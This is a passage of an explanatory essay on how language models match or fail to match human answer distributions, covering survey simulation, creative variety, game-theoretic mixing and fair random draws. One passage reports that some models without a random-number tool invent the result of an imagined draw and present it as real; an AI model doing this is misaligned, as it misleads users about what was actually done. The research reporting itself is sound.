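Their own method adds a second stage of training, which uses differences between groups. A small survey may include only a dozen older rural women, so the percentages for that group will be unreliable. But it will contain many pairs of groups that differ only in whether they live in the country or a town. The method estimates the typical difference across those pairs, then trains the model to make its figures for small groups consistent with that difference. The average distance fell to between 0.103 and 0.113. By their estimate, a pollster could reach the same accuracy with 53% to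 69% fewer real respondents.

This assumes that living in the country shifts opinion by about the same amount in every group. If it makes older women more conservative and younger women less so, the second stage will obscure a real difference.

Huang, Li and Shao also tested trained models on questions and populations that were missing from the training data, with no further adjustment. These are the Wasserstein distances for their largest model, Qwen3-32B, on parts of the World Values Survey:

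| Test | No training | Trained on percentages | Also trained on group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | 0.088 | 0.062 | 0.051 |
| New populations | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.062 |
| Both new | 0.101 | 0.073 | 0.069 |

With both stages, the error fell by about 40% when either the questions or the populations were new, and by 32% when both were. That last reduction ranged from 19% to 49% across the three models tested. A pollster who moves to a new country and a new subject at once should expect an improvement but can't predict its size.

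Correcting a model's percentages afterwards takes fewer resources than changing the model. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) fitted a regression that predicts the share of people who choose an option from the share the model gives it. If the model often gives 60% when the true figure is 25%, the regression lowers its high figures. One to ten real distributions were enough to fit a usable correction.

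Across 15 models and three surveys, this correction improved the match with people's answers by 16.3% on average. It also nearly closed the gap between the two ways of asking. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, before the correction the five main models scored 64 when they answered repeatedly and 80 when they described the distribution. Afterwards they scored about 85 either way. Mentioning a group's characteristics in the prompt made no consistent difference.

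The regression uses only the percentages, without the question or the group. It can therefore correct a model's general tendency, such as giving the top answer too high a percentage, but not an error specific to one group. That may be why Kambhatla and colleagues found that the correction improved the match for some groups and worsened it for others.

### Right totals and wrong groups

A simulation can match the national percentages and still be wrong about many groups within the population. Li and colleagues say that a valid simulation needs structural consistency, meaning that its percentages are right at every level of detail, from men as a whole to young men to young, low-income, rural Black men without a degree. Argyle and colleagues had checked mostly broader groups, and a simulation that is accurate for a broad group may be inaccurate for the smaller groups within it.

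Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three Llama models on survey questions about abortion and unauthorised immigrants. They found that accuracy changed with the level of detail and that the models severely underrepresented minority opinions within groups.

The city example shows how this distorts the differences between groups. The table gives the share who say yes when a model always uses the most common answer in each area. The second question is invented, about a new park:

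| Group | Close the centre: people | Close the centre: model | New park: people | New park: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner city | 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Suburbs | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Whole city | 60% | 50% | 70% | 100% |

On the first question, the model widens a 40-point gap between the areas to 100 points. On the second, it removes a 20-point gap. The same habit can therefore make groups look like opposites when their majorities disagree and identical when their majorities agree.

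This may help explain two earlier findings that Li and colleagues summarise. Boelaert and colleagues found that simulated groups differed from one another much less than real groups do. Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated opinions were close to real ones on average, but that the relationships between people's characteristics and their opinions were often wrong, and sometimes reversed. A researcher using a simulation with the right average could still reach the wrong conclusion about whether older voters are more opposed to a policy.

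Simulated groups also turn into stereotypes. A campaign that relied on the first simulation would write off the suburbs, where two people in five support closing the centre. It could not discover the mistake from the simulated data, which includes no suburban supporters. Asking the model to describe the distribution of answers within each group allows for disagreement, but the percentages may still reflect a stereotype of how the group thinks.

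### Percentages or separate people

If a project needs only percentages, asking the model to describe the distribution is usually better than simulating individuals. A charity that wants a rough estimate of support for a policy before paying for a survey needs one figure per answer, perhaps broken down by group. Simulating individuals would require more model calls and give a worse estimate. If the charity has some real answers, it can use them to correct the model's percentages, or to train the model if the project is big enough to justify the work.

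Jang and colleagues warn that nobody can check a description for a new population in advance without real data. They also advise against replacing real surveys with simulated populations when policy depends on the results. Real answers to a few of the questions would at least show whether the model is far off.

Other projects need to simulate people individually. Some social scientists build simulated towns in which each character's opinion affects what it does next and whom it persuades. A statement that 30% of residents would ignore an evacuation order isn't enough for this, because the simulation must specify which residents stay behind and who their neighbours are. If every character with the same background does the same thing, the simulation may miss rare but important behaviour, such as a household that refuses to leave.

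For these uses, a researcher can vary the wording and order of the options, or use a model trained on human behaviour, such as Centaur. A researcher can also have the model describe the distribution of answers for each type of person, then use a random-number generator to assign an answer to each character. The resulting percentages are as accurate as the model's descriptions, but only for one question at a time.

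Real people's answers to different questions are connected. Suppose half of a town's residents want more buses, and the same half would pay a tax to fund them. Drawing each answer at random, independently of the others, would give the right 50% on each question. But only a quarter of the simulated residents would support both, and another quarter would want the buses but refuse to pay. Each later answer therefore has to depend on the person's earlier ones.

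Models can, to some extent, use a person's other answers to predict their answer to a new question. In *BehaviorBench*, where each personality item had five options, the best model predicted a person's answer correctly 32% of the time from demographic details alone. Another model was correct 49% of the time when it also had the person's answers to the other 49 items.

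## Creative requests

Someone who asks an assistant for a café name, a bedtime story or a metaphor often wants something that most people wouldn't think of. They also have nothing to check the answer against, whereas a pollster can check simulated answers against a real survey.

A café owner who asks for several names needs them to differ enough to be worth choosing between. If a thousand owners each ask for one name, they shouldn't all get the same one, since a café's name is meant to distinguish it from other cafés. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that the variety of short stories and scientific hypotheses across a group falls sharply when people simply copy AI answers.

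### Choosing a target

A distributionally pluralistic model would give each answer as often as people do, so it would repeat their clichés just as often. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that "time is a river" is among the oldest metaphors for time. A poet who wants help with a metaphor for time has probably already thought of it.

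People's answers aren't always better, either. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and eight people to name a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains. In five tries, GPT-4o suggested Silver Mist, Silvermist (twice), Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. The people suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. Their names are far more varied, but many owners would still prefer a name like Luna Mist to one like Greg.

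An assistant could also aim for coverage, novelty or quality, but these goals conflict with one another and with matching the distribution of people's answers. Coverage is how many of the acceptable answers ever come up, so it favours an even spread, in which a good name that one person in 500 would think of appears as often as the most popular one. Novelty favours the rare name over the popular one, and on its own it rewards nonsense. Quality alone favours giving everyone the single best name. For most creative requests, a reasonable compromise is to reject answers below a minimum standard and spread replies as evenly as possible over the rest.

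Human frequencies are still the right target when realism is part of the request. A novelist who needs names for the residents of a village in 1950 will want names that were common then to appear more often than rare ones.

### Counting useful answers

*NoveltyBench* combines variety and quality in one score. It uses 100 prompts written by the researchers and another 1,000 from real ChatGPT conversations. For each prompt, it samples ten responses from each of 20 models at a temperature of 1, then counts the functionally different ones. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. A small model trained on the researchers' own judgements sorted the responses, and it agreed with people on 79% of test pairs.

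The score imagines a user who reads one response and then asks for another with a probability of *p*, set at 0.8:

$$U=\frac{1-p}{1-p^{10}}\sum_{i=1}^{10}p^{\,i-1}\,n_i\,u_i$$

Here *u*ᵢ is a reward model's rating of the quality of response *i*, from 1 to 10, and *n*ᵢ is 1 if the response is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.24, while a model that gives ten different answers, each rated 5, scores 5.

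| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The tiny Llama model was the most varied of the 20, but its answers were so poor that GPT-4o scored higher with fewer than half as many distinct answers. Gemma 2 2B, also very small, had the best score. These models are now old, and the result depends on how patient users are assumed to be, since a user who reads only one response gets more from a larger model.

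Zhang, Diddee and colleagues also tried to increase the variety of three leading models' answers by changing the prompt. Telling the models to give every user a unique answer barely helped. Asking for a different answer while keeping the earlier ones in the conversation worked much better, and made the models' answers roughly as varied as those of the eight people. But this only adds variety within a conversation, so it doesn't help when many users each start a new one.

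### Repetition within and across models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of repetition in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated texts.

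For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's 50 responses had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a phone case.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how high responses with different ideas would score. Jiang and colleagues mention that randomly paired responses score between 0.1 and 0.2, but such pairs usually don't share a topic, and they note in a later revision that the pairs are not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.7, and between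 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of the original tests. So models do repeat themselves, but an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 between models is not much higher than different ideas would produce.

Reading the responses is more informative than measuring their similarity. Jiang and colleagues described 25 models' metaphors for time as forming two clusters, rivers and weavers. But the 750 new metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 models contained one dominant cliché and many rare alternatives. A river appeared in 80.5% and a weaver in 13.6%, with some responses offering several metaphors. Rarer images included pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers. Nobody knows how often people would choose the river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

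*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids embeddings by asking for single words, and it includes a human comparison. The study gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When the prompt was "Pick a word", the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In an older survey, US students had listed members of 20 of the same categories, and only 31% put oak first. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. The gap is large, though the comparison isn't exact because the students wrote lists and the models gave single words.

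One of the two exceptions gives another reason to doubt that models should try to match people's answers. When asked to name a country, 66% of the students named their own, while the models' answers varied among Japan, France, Canada and others.

The census collected one-word answers, which are very different from stories, but it suggests that an owner who tries three assistants will often get the same idea from all three. Asking for something unusual may just produce a different cliché. When asked for an unusual fruit, 44 models said durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34%.

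### How the output format narrows answers

Many apps request answers in JSON, a format that lets programs exchange data in labelled fields. An app that suggests café names might do this to put the name in one box and the slogan in another. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, repeated an earlier version of the census, changing only the prompt to ask for the word in a particular format.

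Asking for JSON raised the share of "serendipity" from 41% to 64% and cut the number of different words from 52 to 36. Across all 31 prompts, the data formats JSON and XML made answers more alike. YAML and CSV had no reliable overall effect, although they too increased the share of "serendipity". Asking for the answer in square brackets made answers slightly more varied, for no known reason. Parikh suspects that training models to use software tools, which often involves JSON, is the main cause of the lost variety.

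The effect was statistically significant in only six of the 44 models individually, and all six moved towards the common answers. The most popular answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories and usually became more popular. But a format can also change a model's most common answer. Claude Fable 5 never chose cerulean as its colour in ordinary chat but always chose it in JSON.

The study used only one wording for each format, so other wordings might have different effects. A developer could let the model answer in ordinary text and then use a program to convert the answer to JSON, though the study didn't test this.

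### Verbalized Sampling step by step

Zhang and colleagues, who traced part of mode collapse to raters' taste for familiar text, propose a remedy that needs no training. Verbalized Sampling asks the model for several candidates with probabilities, and the assistant can then draw one of them:

1. The system prompt tells the model to write five possible responses to each request, and to give each one a numerical probability.
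2. It also says where the responses should come from. They can come from the full range of possible responses, or only from unlikely ones, for example those with a probability below 0.10.
3. The user's request follows unchanged, such as "Write a short story about a bear."
4. The model writes all five candidates in a single reply.
5. A program picks one and shows it to the user. It can give all five equal chances or weight them by the stated probabilities.

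The last step matters because models are poor at random choice. Giving the five candidates equal chances removes the model's preferences among them, while weighting the draw by their stated probabilities brings some of that preference back. If every stated probability is below 0.10, the five add up to less than 0.5, so the program has to rescale them before a weighted draw.

The probability a model states for a bear story has no obvious meaning, and asking for it is useful mainly because it changes what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, while a model asked for a distribution gives a typical spread of jokes.

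In tests on poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, as measured by embeddings, as asking for one response at a time. Larger models gained more. For a story beginning "Without a goodbye", three ordinary responses were all about a woman called Elara who vanishes, leaving Liam to find her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, one story had a friend announce a move to Patagonia by email, another had the last star go out, and a third had a DJ collapse in the middle of a song.

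People noticed the difference too. They rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Plain list of five | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list accounted for nearly all of the improvement, so asking for probabilities as well added little. The probabilities helped more with poems and stories. On simple questions with many correct answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that they could even be a drawback. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, a plain request to list every answer covered 93% of the possible answers, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 78%.

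The method has other weaknesses. The model has to write five stories for every one the user reads, and Zhang and colleagues found that quality drops if the prompt asks for too many at once. The standard version also lowered quality somewhat compared with asking for a single response, though by less in larger models. Versions that had the model reason first, or spread the responses over several turns, avoided this loss in the larger models.

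Newer models still show the loss. *Creative Priming* (2026) reports that when the prompt asked for unlikely responses, AI judges' scores fell from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. The paper's own method has another model first write a creative starting point for each response. It produced less variety but scored above ordinary prompting. Using the two methods together gave the best combined results for creativity.

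### Whether variety costs quality

Other methods increase variety without showing a fall of several points. *XTC* (2026) tests a way of choosing words that excludes the most probable ones. Two AI judges found less repetition and no significant change in overall quality. The main comparison had only 24 pairs of texts per condition, so it could have missed a small loss of quality.

The answer also depends on how researchers measure variety. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and one embedding measure of diversity more than tripled. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. The models may mainly have found new words for the same few comparisons.

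Jain and colleagues argue that the apparent trade-off between diversity and quality may arise because researchers measure both the same way for every kind of task. Overall, AI judges given a description of what should vary in each task agreed with people better than general measures did. But the advantage was unclear for creative writing. On only 15 pairs of texts, the three AI judges' correlations with people's verdicts ranged from 0.67 to 0.87, compared with 0.79 for embeddings, a general measure.

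Quality is at least as hard to measure. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) argues that a single scale can't capture it, because creative work involves both objective standards and taste. People can easily check whether a café name fits on the sign, but they may disagree about whether it is charming. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each response and found that AI judges matched the average rating less well when people disagreed or when responses were about equally good. Some of that drop is inevitable, because small differences are harder to rank. But an AI judge biased toward conventional text would also make any departure from it look like a loss of quality.

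Average quality may be the wrong measure when a user sees several answers and picks one. Suppose one method gives a user five nearly identical names, each rated 7 out of 10, and another gives five different names rated 9, 7, 6, 5 and 3. The average falls from 7 to 6, but the user can now pick a 9. If the assistant instead shows only one of the five at random, the lower average is a real loss, and one user in five gets the name rated 3.

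In the study *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), AI ideas made people's metaphors more apt on average, but they mainly improved the weaker ones. The most creative metaphors gained little or nothing.

### A name for a café

When one owner wants five options, a single reply with five names is enough. The assistant doesn't need to pick names at random, because the owner will choose among them. The names should differ in kind. One might come from the street, another from the owner's family, and a third might be a joke. Five names that all contain "bean" give the owner little choice. If the owner dislikes them all, asking again in the same conversation works well because the earlier names are still in the model's context.

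Serving a thousand owners who each want one name is harder. Suppose the model by default always gives the same obvious name, one that 10% of people would suggest.

| How the assistant chooses | Owners who get the same name |
|---|---|
| Always the model's favourite | 1,000 |
| In proportion to people's suggestions | About 100 get the obvious name |
| Equal chances among the same five names | About 200 for each name |
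| Equal chances among 50 good names | About 20 for each name |

The result in the third row is a risk with Verbalized Sampling. Five candidates can look varied within one reply, but if the model writes the same five for everyone, each name still goes to about 200 cafés.

Even a large pool of names leaves some overlap. With *M* equally likely names, the chance that an owner shares theirs with none of the other 999 is

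$$\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^{999}$$

That is about 37% for a pool of 1,000 names and 90% for 10,000. A developer can avoid the overlap entirely by having a program record the names it has given out and never reuse one. This takes only 1,000 good names, if the model can produce that many.

Often it is better for the assistant to ask about the café. If it learns that two sisters are opening one in a former pharmacy, it can suggest a name that would suit nobody else, without choosing at random. Sharing a name also matters much less to cafés in different countries than to two on the same street.

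### Where sameness is right

Once the owner has chosen a name, the assistant should use it on the menu, the website and the sign.

The same applies to a continuing character. If a detective limps and dislikes dogs in the first chapter, readers will think it's a mistake when the detective sprints or plays with a dog in the twelfth, unless the story explains the change. The plot of each chapter should still be new. Similarly, a magazine's house style fixes spelling, tone and headline format for every writer, while the articles differ. An assistant working on either needs the fixed details in its prompt, because it could otherwise change them each time it generates text.

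Some users want no variation. For example, a child who asks for last night's bedtime story again will object to a new ending, however original it is.

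## Games, random picks and lotteries

Making the same move every time can lose a game. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock loses every round once the opponent notices and switches to paper. Choosing among the three moves at random, with equal chances, gives the opponent no pattern to use. This is an example of a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among moves at random with fixed probabilities.

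Tax offices choose returns to audit at random for the same reason. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case, in which a model guards four servers and can inspect only one at a time. They told the models to give each server an equal chance of inspection. An attacker would then succeed 75% of the time, whichever server they chose. But over 1,024 separate replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one server only about once in a thousand times, so an attacker who knew this would succeed 99.9% of the time.

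### Solving a game of matching pennies

The right mix isn't always an even one. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, used a game in which two players, Row and Column, choose at the same moment. Row does better when the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column does better when they don't. These are the prizes in dollars:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
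| Row plays Top | Row 10*k*, Column 10 | Row 10, Column 20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row 10, Column 20 | Row 20, Column 10 |

The multiplier *k* is 2, 4 or 8, so Row's prize for matching on Top is $20, $40 or $80. In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their mix while the other's stays the same. Suppose Row plays Top with probability *p*. Column's average prize is then

$$\text{Left: } 10p+20(1-p)\qquad\qquad \text{Right: } 20p+10(1-p)$$

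The two are equal when *p* is 1/2. If Row played Top any more often, Column would do best by always playing Right. Now suppose Column plays Left with probability *q*. Row's average prize is

$$\text{Top: } 10kq+10(1-q)\qquad\qquad \text{Bottom: } 10q+20(1-q)$$

These are equal when *kq* = 1, so Column should play Left with probability 1/*k*, or one time in eight when *k* is 8.

Raising Row's prize therefore changes how Column should play but not how Row should. If Row always plays Top to try for the $80 prize, an opponent who knows this always plays Right, and Row gets $10 a round instead of the equilibrium average of $18.75.

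The right mix depends on the opponent's incentives, not on how people usually play, so this kind of randomness is not distributional pluralism. Foster took the game from a 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt, in which 96% of people chose Top when *k* was 8. A researcher simulating those people would want a model to choose Top 96% of the time. A model that played that way for money would lose to anyone who knew its strategy, since Column could average $19.60 by always playing Right, compared with $15 in equilibrium.

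### Choosing a mix and carrying it out

A model can fail at such a game by choosing the wrong mix or by failing to carry out the right one. Foster tested for each failure separately in three open-weight models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). None of the commercial models is its maker's strongest.

In the first test, the models played the game. The prompt listed the prizes and said that this was a one-time decision, but didn't mention randomness. When the models reasoned first and *k* was 8, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, much like the people in 2001. In many replies, the model worked out the right mix and then ignored it. Foster read 16 of Gemma's replies, and in all of them Gemma calculated the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. In one, it noted that in equilibrium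 it would be flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top.

An average can also hide a lack of mixing. In all 1,440 of its replies as Row with *k* at 2, Gemma chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Foster had listed Top first in half of the prompts, so Gemma chose Top in exactly half of its replies, which is the equilibrium share.

In the second test, which had no opponent, the prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability, between 1% and 99%, and the other letter the rest of the time. When the odds were unequal, four of the six models chose the more likely letter every time after reasoning. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, while a perfect sampler would have chosen it about 166 times. Reasoning doubled Qwen's average error from 9 to 18 percentage points.

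Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, which they could compare with the stated probability. All six models used the tool in nearly every reply to the second test, and their average errors fell from a range of 15.5 to 18.7 points to a range of 0.9 to 3.0. A perfect sampler would have shown an error of 1.3 to 2.5 points with this many replies, so the tool essentially solved the problem of giving answers in stated proportions.

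The tool helped less in the game, where each model had to decide whether to randomise and with what probabilities. The table shows how the models played as Row when *k* was 8, and how much an opponent who learned their habits could earn above the equilibrium prize. That gain is averaged over both roles and all versions of the game.

| Model | Drew a number | Played Top (equilibrium 50%) | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
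|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 55% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 58% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 55% | 74% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 78% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 1% | 99% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 92% | 53% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero, but the other four models remained exploitable. Gemma used the tool in 98% of its decisions when *k* was 2, but almost stopped using it once the large prize made Top look attractive. Nemotron drew numbers nearly every time but often used the wrong probabilities. When it played Column with *k* at 8, it chose Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%.

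Playing Top is reasonable in a single game against a stranger. If Column is equally likely to play Left or Right, Top earns $45 on average when *k* is 8, and Bottom earns $15. Playing Top is riskier when the same model acts for thousands of users, because an opponent can learn how the model plays from one user's game and exploit that against the others. Foster suggests that where the right mix is known, users should state it and supply the tool instead of leaving both to the model.

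*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) also separates the decision to randomise from the ability to do so. It uses a game in which each player has seven horses of different speeds and races one per round until none are left. Picking at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium. Before each round, a program picked a horse at random and offered it to the model. The weaker models mostly ignored the offer, even when the prompt said that random play was the equilibrium. With that hint, the stronger models accepted the random pick more often when they played one another, but against weak opponents they dropped it and exploited their habits. That is reasonable, because random play protects a player from exploitation but doesn't take advantage of an opponent's mistakes.

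### The step at 50%

Yang and Zhang (2025) had already found the same preference for the more likely option in *Failure to Mix*. They asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the prompt asked for 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2% of replies. In all eight models they tested, the share of "1" answers stayed near 0% until the requested probability reached 50%, then jumped to nearly 100%, whereas a faithful model's share would rise steadily. Raising Gemini's temperature to the maximum made almost no difference.

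The step outweighed even the models' bias towards particular words. Gemini chose "sun" far more often than "moon" when the prompt set even odds, but never chose "sun" when the prompt set its probability at 49%.

Yang and Zhang also tried a task from genetics. To measure how active genes are, a laboratory counts short fragments of genetic material and matches each one to a gene. Some fragments fit two similar genes equally well. In the prompt, 1,000 fragments had matched only gene A and 1,500 only gene B. The model had to assign one more fragment, which fitted both, so that the totals would still reflect the genes' real activity. The best method is to choose A with a probability of 40% and B with a probability of 60%. All five models they tested worked this out, but then answered B almost every time.

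One wrong assignment hardly matters, but these errors all favour the same gene. If a laboratory sent 1,000 such fragments in separate requests and the model assigned them all to B, gene A's share of the total would fall from 40% to about 29%. The assignments should match a frequency in the data, so the task needs generative calibration rather than a defence against an opponent. A program that handles all the fragments together can do this simply and without random choices, by assigning 400 to A and 600 to B.

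The models were less likely to consider mixing when a game was put in a business setting. In one prompt, a start-up chooses between a luxury and an affordable product, and earns nothing if a larger rival makes the same choice. If their choices differ, the start-up earns $10 million from luxury or $15 million from affordable. In equilibrium, it chooses luxury 60% of the time. In a sample reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the rival would expect the start-up to pursue the larger payoff, and therefore chose luxury. A rival that asked the same model the same question could predict this choice and match it, leaving the start-up with nothing.

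### Base models are harder to predict

Post-training generally narrows models' answers, which also makes the models easier to beat at games. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7. The base model also gave 7 most often, but its answers were spread much more evenly.

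The models then played 500 games of rock-paper-scissors, each with ten rounds, against a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always played the move that beat the model's most likely one. The larger base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%. Meta's own post-trained version won 17% and lost 67%. In a game of hide-and-seek against a similar program, the base model escaped 76% of the time and Meta's version 31%. A perfectly random hider would escape about 86% of the time. The post-trained models also became more predictable after a win or a tie, while the base models showed no such consistent pattern.

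The base model is therefore better, but still not good enough to rely on. It lost many more rounds of rock-paper-scissors than it won, whereas random play would break even on average.

West and Potts found a similar contrast in poetry. People compared four-line poems that the base model and two post-trained models wrote on four topics. They rated the base model's poem the most original on every topic, and a post-trained model's poem the most pleasant. Their overall preferences matched pleasantness more than originality, and they preferred the base model's poem on only one topic. Four topics provide only slight evidence, but the result fits other evidence that raters favour familiar text.

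### Turning a random number into a choice

Models can use randomness much better than they can produce it. Gu and colleagues gave models a random number between 0 and 1 to use in choosing from a list. With seven colours and the number 0.639, a Qwen model divided the range into seven equal parts, found that the number fell in the fifth, and answered with the fifth colour, purple. Over many requests, all but the two smallest Qwen models spread their choices evenly. Qwen models with at least 8 billion parameters could also produce numbers that followed a bell curve. This explains why GPT-4o failed when Jang and colleagues had it invent the random number itself.

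Letting a model write and run its own code should solve the problem, but whether it does depends on the system around the model. A program calculates "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run code, each request started a fresh copy of the programming environment, probably with the same seed, so the results kept repeating. Telling the models to take the seed from the current time fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but the older Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction. Requests sent at almost the same moment could still produce biased results. Gu and colleagues recommend a separate tool that keeps its place in the sequence of random numbers from one request to the next.

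### Ten picks in a row

A model that can see its earlier picks often gets the overall proportions right, but in a way that makes each new pick easier to predict. Foster had the six models make ten decisions in a row with a record of their previous choices. At even odds, five of them chose each letter about half the time, but they did so by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, whereas independent draws would switch half the time. An opponent who had seen only the last move could therefore guess the next one correctly at least four times in five.

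The models also stayed closer to the expected proportions than independent draws would. All 48 of Gemma's sequences had exactly five of each letter, although independent draws would give that split in only about 12. When the prompt asked for one letter a third of the time, Gemma chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, where independent draws would again do so in about 12.

Yang and Zhang saw the same correction within single replies. When a model had to give two answers and "1" was supposed to come up 49% of the time, it nearly always gave "0" first and then balanced it with "1".

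Models also avoid repeats, as people do when they try to invent random numbers. West and Potts asked models for ten random numbers from 0 to 10. The most common result from the post-trained models was a list with no repeats, which random draws would produce only about once in 650 lists. The base model's lists had about as many repeats as random draws would.

Whether this regularity matters depends on what the picks are for. A pollster who asks for 20 simulated answers with a 70/30 split is happy to get exactly 14 and 6. A teacher who divides ten pupils into two teams wants five in each. But if a poker player bluffs exactly once in every five hands, opponents can predict when the next bluff is due.

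### Dice, shuffles and prize draws

A program can easily roll fair dice. An assistant asked for a roll should use such a program and say so, because a reply of "You rolled a 4" looks the same whether or not anything was drawn. Models without a tool sometimes invent a draw. According to Foster's keyword search, the reasoning behind 65% of Gemma's replies to the stated-probability test and 82% of Nemotron's included the result of an imagined draw. An invented roll may not matter much in a family board game, but an assistant without a random-number tool should still tell players that it is making up the number.

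Shuffling also needs a program. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to write a multiple-choice question with four options, and the models strongly favoured putting the right answer at C. A pupil who noticed could score well without studying. The model can write the question, but a program should then put the options in random order. A program should also shuffle a deck of cards or a list of speakers, because a model that avoids repeats and runs would probably produce an order that looks well mixed but isn't random.

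People also need to be able to check the result of a prize draw. If a club with 100 members asked GPT-4o to pick the winning ticket, number 42 would win most of the time. Even with a fair program, the losers can't check whether the organiser ran it once or kept running it until a friend won.

In Foster's experiment, the program calculated every random number from a seed fixed in advance and stored the results, so anyone with the records could repeat each draw and compare. A prize draw needs one more safeguard, because an organiser who chooses the seed could try several in private. The organiser can instead close the entries, publish the numbered list, and announce a rule for picking the winner from a public number that nobody controls, such as that evening's national lottery result. Anyone can then apply the rule and find the same winner. An assistant can help write and explain the rule,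 but it shouldn't pick the winning ticket.

### Lotteries among people with equal claims

A lottery can also be a fair way to decide who gets something that can't be divided, such as a kidney, a school place or a job interview. Jain, Creel and Wilson argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) that systems that rank people for such goods should often include a lottery.

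Their argument starts from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is a reason fairness requires a person to receive something. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, have waited equally long and are alike in every other relevant way. Giving it to one of them by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, ignores the other's claim. A draw gives each patient a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim.

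Broome extends this to unequal claims. If equal claims call for equal chances, it would be strange for someone with a slightly weaker claim to get no chance. Broome therefore proposes a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims get better chances. If the patients' claims rest on survival chances of 51% and 49%, they would have those same chances of getting the kidney.

Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, objects that a weighted lottery can have very bad results when claims are very unequal. If one patient had a 99% chance of survival and the other 1%, the second would still win one draw in a hundred, which would be terrible for the first. Jain, Creel and Wilson accept this and suggest a partial lottery. With 100 places, for example, the 50 people with the strongest claims get places outright, and the next 100 enter a weighted draw for the other 50.

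Their second argument doesn't depend on Broome's theory. The scores that rank people are uncertain, and if many organisations use the same scores, the same people are rejected everywhere. Suppose four employers have the same applicants, all equally good, and each interviews a quarter of them. If the employers share one ranking, 75% of the applicants get no interview. If each employer draws lots separately, about 32% get none (0.75⁴).

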